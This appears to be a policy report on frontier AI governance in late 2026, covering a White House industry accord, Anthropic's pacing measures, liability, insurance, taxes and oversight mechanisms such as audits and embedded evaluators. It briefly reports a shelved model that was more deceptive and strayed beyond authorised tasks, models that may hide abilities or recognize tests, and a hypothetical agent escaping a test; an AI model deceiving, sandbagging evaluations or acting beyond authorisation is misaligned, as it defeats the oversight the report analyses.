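On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It should also ensure that models don't break into other systems.
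2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is more specific than the commitments of 2023, especially about who has to check whom. If a company follows it properly, bad news about a model should reach directors with the power to act. That would address the kind of failure the *New York Times* described at OpenAI, where executives reportedly disregarded warnings from employees.

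But the accord sets no penalty for ignoring the auditors and no limit on speed, so Gan finds that it would not slow the race. Auditors report to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish what they find, so a rival would still struggle to know whether a company was keeping its promises. The signatories did agree to meet regularly on safety standards, and they left open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

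Trump called the accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. The vice president also presented working with AI companies as an alternative to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start, while the White House adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Companies could even gain from signing the accord if it makes legislation less likely. But it could also be more useful than its lack of penalties suggests if it gives a later law something to build on.

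### The model that OpenAI held back

The day before the signing, news emerged that OpenAI had made a clearer sacrifice by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive than OpenAI wanted and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

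OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales from a finished product, which is more than any signed commitment had required. The decision also fits the view that ordinary incentives can sometimes be enough. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or does things they haven't allowed, and another public incident so soon after the one involving Hugging Face would have been expensive. Those incentives would be less likely to be enough if customers loved a model that was dangerous mainly to other people.

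Outsiders could see that OpenAI had not released the model, but they could not repeat the tests or see how OpenAI used the model internally. A developer can still use a shelved model to help build the next one. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and said the same month that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Customers therefore got a new model about six weeks late, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its research slowed at all.

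### Anthropic's threshold and its November steps

On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold that its own safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets this threshold if it either observes a large enough acceleration or expects one. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

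The company made the announcement in an amended securities filing shortly before its shares began trading. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so the announcement carries more weight than a blog post would have. But the February revision had removed the commitment to pause, so the announcement did not by itself halt training.

Some restraint followed on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described the steps Anthropic was already taking on its own. The table lists the main steps, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments.

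| Step | What Anthropic gives up | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| No use of a new frontier model in capabilities research for 14 days after training | Two weeks of help from its newest model | Nothing directly, though embedded evaluators could inspect usage records |
| Pretraining of the next model postponed from November to at least January | Six weeks or more | At most a later release, which could have other causes |
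| No general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Sales of its newest models | Whether a release takes place |
| Over 100 more technical staff moved to alignment, security and safeguards | Work on capabilities, including by senior leaders | Little, apart from what staff say |
| Restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models | Money and convenience | Little, since publishing details could help attackers |

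Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic delayed training its latest frontier model because it wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

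Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a rival that kept going for six weeks would have models that handle tasks about a quarter longer. In Gan's scenario, the only developer to wait six weeks loses almost 4 percent of its expected value.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading that day, after falling below their initial price the week before. Investors may think that better security and alignment will help the business, or that the proposed laws would suit Anthropic, or they may have been reacting to something else. One day's trading isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. But if a reputation for being careful raises a company's value, some delays hurt it less than they do in the race models, and other companies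 have less reason to fear them.

Stopping general release keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but unlike postponing pretraining, it lets the developer go on using the model in its own research. Rivals and governments also learn less about how far ahead the developer is, and this kind of hidden progress can undermine pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Is a two-week wait worth anything?

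The 14-day wait deals most directly with automated AI research. Amodei describes it as a first small step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement. He wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

The mathematician Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the pledge is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a system that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days, and only if no progress was made during the waits.

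The real delay would probably be much shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model lets them work 20 percent faster, waiting 14 days for it delays their progress by a little over two days, or two weeks over six generations. With the same speedup, a 90-day wait would delay it by about 15 days per generation. The delay grows as models get better at research. If each new model doubled the speed of work, a 14-day wait would delay progress by a week.

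The two weeks may be more useful for finding problems than for slowing the field, because safety and security staff can use the new model from the start, before the capabilities teams can. Whether 14 days is long enough depends on how quickly tests can reveal a fault. OpenAI, for example, took months to notice the shared message board.

Häggström's larger complaint is that Anthropic offers the longer wait only if its competitors have to accept it too. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do. Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. None of these explains why a company acting alone should wait 14 days but not 60. The most plausible explanation is the pressure not to fall behind, which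 the employees described in July.

### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that it should stay in the race because its example improves the whole industry, an effect Amodei calls a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and good practices attract talented people whom competitors also want to hire. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

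The history of safety frameworks gives this some support. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the governments at Seoul also asked for such frameworks, so hiring was not the only pressure. The low scores also suggest that frameworks spread more easily than strict standards did. The employees' statement is more encouraging for pacing itself, because it suggests that many people these companies want to keep would welcome a slower race.

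Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company encourages its rivals both to copy some of its safety practices and to race harder towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad bargain because he believes even the best current practices are far from adequate. He also slightly doubts the hiring signal. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about, and other companies would then overestimate its importance.

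Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field, and that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead, since a company in second place could keep much of its good influence while speeding up the others less.

Neither of them measures how much influence a company would lose by dropping back or how much its rivals would slow down, and their disagreement depends on both. In Gan's scenario, rivals barely react to a small act of restraint, which would make falling slightly behind less valuable than Mowshowitz suggests and limit what Anthropic can achieve by example. But Gan's model leaves out hiring and reputation, the forces Amodei relies on.

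Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that the company sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. The November delay is a fairly clear example of a possible sacrifice, and it tests the race-to-the-top theory. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails the same day. A matching delay that embedded evaluators could confirm would be much stronger evidence for the theory.

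## How can liability, insurance, taxes and subsidies change the reward for speed?

Anthropic's November delay is voluntary, and the company can end it at any time, but courts, insurers and tax authorities can make rushing less profitable for every developer, including those that don't want to wait. An invented example shows how large the change has to be. Releasing a model a month early earns a company $5 billion and adds a 0.1 percent chance of an accident that does $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, four times the gain, but a company that bears none of it will still release early.

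### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability is a legal duty to compensate the people one has harmed. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

If the company could pay the full $20 trillion, strict liability would give it an expected bill of $20 billion, and it would wait. A negligence rule would have the same effect only if a court treated the early release itself as careless, which is doubtful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that courts in practice compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. If every developer tests for four weeks, a company that does the same may owe nothing, even if four weeks is far too short.

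American law nominally imposes strict liability for defective products, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how it has drifted back towards negligence for faults in design and warnings. An injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Either is hard to show for an AI model if even its makers can't explain what went wrong.

But no company can pay $20 trillion. If this one can pay at most $1 trillion, its expected bill is $1 billion even under strict liability, so it still releases. Waiting would be the better choice only if the company had more than $5 trillion to lose. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. In Gan's race model, a catastrophe destroys everything the developers own, so a lawsuit could recover nothing.

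The US government relies on liability to make AI safe, which leaves a serious gap because nobody can sue after an extinction. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI's creators liable for what they build (Bracken, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). Six days later he again refused to give the companies a "liability shield" and referred to an employee's warning of a 10 percent chance of extinction (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). Refusing the shield makes sense, because a shield would lower the company's expected bill from $1 billion to nothing, but liability is least useful against the danger he mentioned. He also said that the companies could slow down any time they wanted to, which overlooks what they would lose to rivals.

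Liability also misses harm that a court can't trace to one company. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, points out on the blog of the legal research institute LawAI that a developer advancing the frontier may lead its rivals to hurry and take less care. He thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to hold the first developer responsible for what the rivals then do. A developer that is held liable may also pass on the cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to other businesses. In one case, making the provider liable raises its fees without increasing anyone's investment in safety.

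Several proposals in Congress would strengthen liability:

- A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care, though it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that others misuse or that go rogue, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports.
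- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties are the people whose losses a developer has the least reason to count.

Amodei wants to keep liability based on fault. He writes in his November essay that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz quotes and endorses this passage. Legislation and liability can reinforce each other. If a law required 60 days of testing, a company that skipped the tests would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care. But a fault-based rule still leaves the company in the example with an expected bill of at most $1 billion.

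### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that nobody could compensate. He would therefore have courts add punitive damages when a company causes harm it can pay for but could have caused a catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down several hospitals' computers before engineers stop it. The company would pay for the harm to the hospitals, and a further sum for the much larger disaster it had risked.

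In the example, these damages would have to add more than $4 billion to the company's expected bill of $1 billion. If the early release also brings a 1 percent chance of a near miss, an award of just over $400 billion would be enough, and the company could pay it. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, the award would have to exceed $4 trillion, which is more than the company has. With these numbers, the damages would deter the early release only if near misses were more than four times as likely as catastrophes.

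Weil accepts that his proposal is weak against dangers unlikely to give such warnings. A model that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped may be one of them. Courts would also have to decide how close an accident came to disaster. For the Hugging Face incident, a court would have had little evidence beyond personal judgements like Amodei's about what a more capable swarm could do.

Even so, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) defends liability as the main instrument because it deals directly with the risk that developers impose on others. Weil was responding to three scholars who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators took over. Their view fits the largest risks better, because a regulator can act before the first accident. Weil's proposal is more attractive for dangers that grow gradually and cause many small failures along the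 way.

### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay before anything goes wrong. Weil's framework, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, would require more coverage from developers whose models have more dangerous capabilities. Insurers could then charge careless developers more.

The price of insurance alone would hardly slow anyone. Trout puts the limit of commercial cover for one company at about $20 billion. A fair premium for that much cover against an extra 0.1 percent risk is $20 million, tiny compared with the $5 billion gain. Insurers might charge much more than a fair price for such an unfamiliar risk. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and probably to offer nothing much above $500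 million. Even at 10 percent, $500 million of cover would cost only $50 million a year.

Insurers can have more influence by inspecting developers, setting conditions and refusing to cover a model that hasn't passed certain tests. If the law requires cover, a refusal stops the release. But insurance weakens a developer's reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for part of the harm from an accident. Whether insurance makes AI safer therefore depends on how much work insurers put into prevention.

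Trout thinks a broad insurance requirement with low limits would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He would rather require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as attacks on infrastructure, and ban self-insurance. The developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear power companies did. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to share the risk. A mutual would also give each developer a financial stake in its rivals' safety, since all of them would pay for one member's accident. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund his research.

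Insurers are moving away from such cover. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects many insurers to adopt these forms. One expert suggests in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that some insurers may instead cover AI for a higher premium.

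Only a state could back insurers against a $20 trillion accident, and even a state might not manage it. American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Trout suggests the government could act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer according to its risk. In the example, the fair charge for the early month would be $20 billion. He notes that if a disaster left nobody to compensate, the premium would in effect be a tax on risk.

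### Taxes on risk and on computing power

A tax on risk works even if the company could never pay for the disaster, because the company pays the tax whether or not the disaster happens. Any charge above $5 billion would persuade the company in the example to wait. Like any penalty, the tax can be too low, since a tax authority that put the added risk at 0.02 percent would charge only $4 billion.

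*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk. A tax that is high enough for a worried developer may be too low for an optimistic one, which is also the most likely to hurry.

Computing power is easier to measure than risk, but a tax on it makes safety research more expensive as well. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety. If the companies are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only when

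θ > α/β,

where α measures how strongly safety responds to the computing power spent on it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a company starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Computing power then gets cheaper, so the company doubles what it uses for both purposes. If θ is 2, its chance of avoiding disaster falls to 86 percent, because the stronger system is much harder to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 91 percent. A tax on computing power would therefore make disaster less likely in the first case and more likely in the second. Jensen and colleagues checked their result numerically but didn't prove it, and nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models.

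A tax on capabilities research alone would avoid penalising safety work, but inspectors would have to tell the two apart, and some safety research also makes models more capable. The tax would have to be steep, since halving capabilities research gained only four months in Gan's race scenario.

The revenue could pay for safety research, as Jones also suggested. Gan examines a single regulated developer that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period. If customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during that period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the initial risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Taking the computing power from capabilities research instead delays new models, but customers can lose less this way when research already uses most of the developer's computing power.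 At one frontier developer, at least 73 percent of computing costs in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan finds that customers there would lose less if the computing power came from research. These figures leave out competition, which would cancel part of the gain.

### Paying for safety

Governments can also reward care directly. They have good reason to subsidise safety research, because a developer pays for it up front while rivals share the results. Subsidies are less useful for slowing a release. In the example, the company gains $5 billion from releasing early and expects to pay $1 billion in damages, so a reward for waiting would have to exceed $4 billion. That payment would be worthwhile for society if it avoided $20 billion of expected harm, but companies would then gain by threatening to hurry.

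A subsidy for computing power can increase the danger even if it goes to a careful company. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large subsidy to one company makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may only intensify the race. When safety becomes much harder as performance improves, giving no subsidy can be better than halving the price of computing power for any company.

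Choosing to help the more careful company doesn't solve this. If it gets ahead, its rivals may cut corners to catch up, and the extra danger can outweigh its caution. Jensen and colleagues find that helping it is reliably better than helping a rival only if the rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. The result about very large subsidies also assumes that companies value performance only as a way to win. A subsidised leader that expects large profits from each improvement would still have a reason to hurry.

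### What investors and employees can reveal

Disclosure to investors can bring out credible information about AI research, as Anthropic's securities filing showed. In a new analysis, Gan uses the filing to examine how the company can shift computing power between research and customers. A company may take fewer risks if it knows investors will hear about them.

But shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. If the company in the example is worth $1 trillion, an early release brings them $5 billion and exposes them to an expected loss of $1 billion, so they would prefer it even if everyone were completely honest about the danger. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy has more reason to object, because some of the $20 trillion in harm would fall on its other investments.

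Insurers' exclusions may make directors more careful about what they say about AI. The insurer Berkley now offers an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors from lawsuits. It removes coverage for claims over any statement or disclosure about AI, according to Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog. Directors with such a policy could have to pay for a misleading statement themselves. Investors might recover less, because directors have much less money than insurers.

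Employees often know about a danger before investors do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects staff who manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. This can raise the expected cost of neglecting safety, because regulators may also hear a warning that the company ignores. But a report can only change the company's decision if someone who receives it can impose a large enough penalty or stop the release.

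### Shrinking the prize

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI, for example those above 1 percent of the world's output. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. It also gives developers less reason to race, because the winner would keep less of the profit.

In the main scenario of Gan's race model, the prize makes up half of everything the three developers have at stake. If the winner had to give two-thirds of the prize to outsiders, this share would fall to a quarter. A developer would then accept a month of delay if it lowered the accumulated hazard by at least 4.5 percent, instead of 8.3 percent. Gan finds that with a prize of this size, developers cut the share of computing power they use for capabilities research from 50 to 8 percent, and the risk of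 catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

Sharing half the prize equally among the three developers would have the same effect in the model. The winner would keep more than if it gave two-thirds away, but the losers would also have more to lose in a catastrophe. A flat tax on profits would not slow the race, because it would shrink the prize and the developers' profits from their other business in the same proportion. A tax would reduce the incentive to race only if it fell more heavily on the winner's extra profits.

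A voluntary clause is a weak version of this. If only one company signs, its rivals still compete for the full prize, and its own investors may prefer to invest elsewhere. OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, but it dropped the limits when it restructured in 2025. Founders may also want to be first for power or fame, which they can't share out like profits.

Profit sharing and a tax on the winner's extra profits are therefore the most direct ways to reduce the gain from being first. A charge for early release can offset that gain, and a very large subsidy can put one developer so far ahead that its rivals can't catch up. Liability, near-miss damages and ordinary insurance premiums affect only the cost of an accident, and the threat of a lawsuit affects that cost only up to the amount the company can pay.

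Taxes on risk also leave the prize unchanged, but they can still greatly reduce the danger. In Gan's scenario, the risk fell to 33 percent once developers counted all the danger they added. With both the tax and the smaller prize, a developer would accept another month of delay if it lowered the accumulated hazard by 1.5 percent, and the risk would be between 12 and 33 percent.

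## Which guardrails limit danger, and what can each one miss?

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, lets its own researchers use it from April and sells it to the public in July. Taxes and lawsuits change what each step costs the company, while a guardrail can forbid a step altogether. The choice of step matters because a test in June may protect customers, but researchers will already have used the model for two months to help build its successor.

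The table describes eight kinds of guardrail in their usual form.

| Guardrail | What it measures | Who decides | What happens on failure | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk assessment | The developer's own estimate of each danger | The developer | Criticism, or a fine if a law requires the report | Only if the developer includes unreleased models |
| Testing before release | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards | The developer, or an agency that can block a release | Repairs and delay, if anyone can insist on them | Usually not |
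| Outside audit | Whether the company follows its stated rules | The auditor judges and the company acts | A bad report | Only if the rules do |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company lets them see | The evaluators judge and the company acts | A warning to the company, a regulator or the public | Yes |
| Incident reports | Failures that have already happened | The developer, which has to notice them | An investigation, or a fine for silence | It depends on what counts as an incident |
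| Capability threshold | Whether a model has a specified ability | Usually the developer | Stronger safeguards | Yes, if tests come before internal use |
| Government cap on assessed risk | The estimated chance of a catastrophe | A regulator | The developer must stop or lower the risk | Yes, if the cap applies before release |
| Speed limit on automated research | How long a model has existed before it helps build the next | The law sets the wait and an auditor checks it | A penalty | Yes, this is its purpose |

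Reports and audits mostly produce information that someone else has to act on. Whether a test does more depends on who can stop a model that fails it, and the two leading American developers disagree about this.

### Two plans for a federal law

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes five principles for American legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them as follows:

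1. Companies assess the risks every time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. They also disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, and it can also block training or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
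3. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a new model may help improve later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei had asked for less in June. He wanted to make the government's voluntary tests mandatory and thought tougher rules might be needed later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The main additions in November are the power over internal use and the two limits on speed.

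OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require companies to evaluate severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year, report critical incidents and protect model weights. The most capable models would also need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, before public release.

Under this plan, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

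The deadline stops a slow agency from causing a pause that nobody chose. It also means that a government could weaken the test just by underfunding CAISI. The published findings would still put some pressure on a company, since they could count against it in court.

OpenAI writes that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that the choice belongs to democratic governments. But its plan gives the government information about the pace and no means of changing it. CAISI would develop ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and certified assessors would regularly examine highly capable models in internal use. OpenAI starts this way because CAISI first has to build up its expertise, which is a fair reason. If an agency that can't yet judge models well had a veto, it could block harmless models and let dangerous ones through. OpenAI wrote the plan before the summer's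 incidents, though, so its view may have changed.

### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Main duties for frontier developers | Can officials block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | No |
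| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Yes, on the EU market |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In effect | None; testing before release is voluntary | No |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which few other rules require. But each company chooses its own safety limits, and the highest fine is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, releasing a model a month early earned a company $5 billion, 5,000 times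 that fine.

New York's legislators first passed a stronger bill, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators then agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The final version sets up a state office to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

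The EU has the strongest powers of the four. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. It can also restrict a model or take it off the European market, which could hurt a company much more than the fine. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 to postpone rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, did not change these dates.

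But the EU's duties depend on a model reaching the market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own researchers could avoid many of these duties. American developers also do much of their work beyond the Commission's practical reach.

The United States has not settled which level of government may write these rules. In a March framework, the White House (2026) asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to bar states from regulating AI development. It also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. If Congress did only this, it would remove the main binding American rules on frontier safety without replacing them with anything comparable.

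OpenAI also supports overriding state laws on frontier safety, but only after Congress has passed a law that covers the same risks. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state law at most on the specific points it already covers.

The usual argument for overriding the states, that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules, is currently weak for frontier safety, because OpenAI itself says the measures in California, New York and Illinois share common requirements. The argument would be stronger if states demanded conflicting tests or different waiting periods.

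Congress may take up the question soon, since Democrats will control both houses from January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the administration to veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a strong law would need many Republican votes.

### What a company can leave out of its own report

A published risk assessment, required or not, depends on the company that writes it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers both released and unreleased models. It lists several limitations, including that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes and may recognize tests more often than it believes.

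The report disclosed less about automated AI research. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

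The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. It was misleading because most readers would have imagined a number well below 2, and because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at 2. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

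Despite the understatement, the reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The episode shows that a threshold is hard to apply when nobody can measure the quantity precisely. METR's later estimate of the speed-up had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had not crossed a threshold of two if the whole interval must be above it, but had crossed it by a wide margin if any part is enough. A law that sets a threshold therefore also has to specify who has the burden of proof when the estimate is uncertain. When a danger may be hard to reverse, it makes sense to put that burden on the developer, which has the data and can pay for better measurements.

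A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic's August report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be improvements, because early thresholds were often vague. But to check whether the company kept its original promise, an outsider has to compare several versions of the policy.

Outside criticism seems to help only slowly. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR's main finding was that kind of acceleration.

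### Auditors and embedded evaluators

OpenAI's proposed annual audit would check whether a company follows its safety framework and the law. Even a good audit can miss the danger, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. A year between audits is also a long time at the current pace of progress. The White House Accord has a similar weakness, since its auditors check the company's own controls.

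Embedded evaluators can look at whatever seems important, as often as they like. Outside access has grown quickly during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act without authorisation. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, making such access permanent, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026).

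The terms of a review affect what it can find. This autumn, for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Under terms that predated the new arrangement, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, although it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find gaps in its argument, but not facts that the company left out.

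METR's study of AI research at Anthropic went much further. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked inside the company and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data it saw, which included computing power for each stage of training, test scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, Lorica notes, so it saw less than an employee could.

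The public saw only part of what METR had learned, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. Anthropic said it made redactions to keep out confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to the findings, which is valuable because readers at least know that something is missing.

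Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because rivals would want evidence about what makes AI research faster, and publishing it could speed up the race. But the same reason would justify removing almost any inconvenient evidence about research. Anthropic could give a regulator the full version in confidence, which Amodei's first principle allows for sensitive information. Mowshowitz supports a quicker route suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic.

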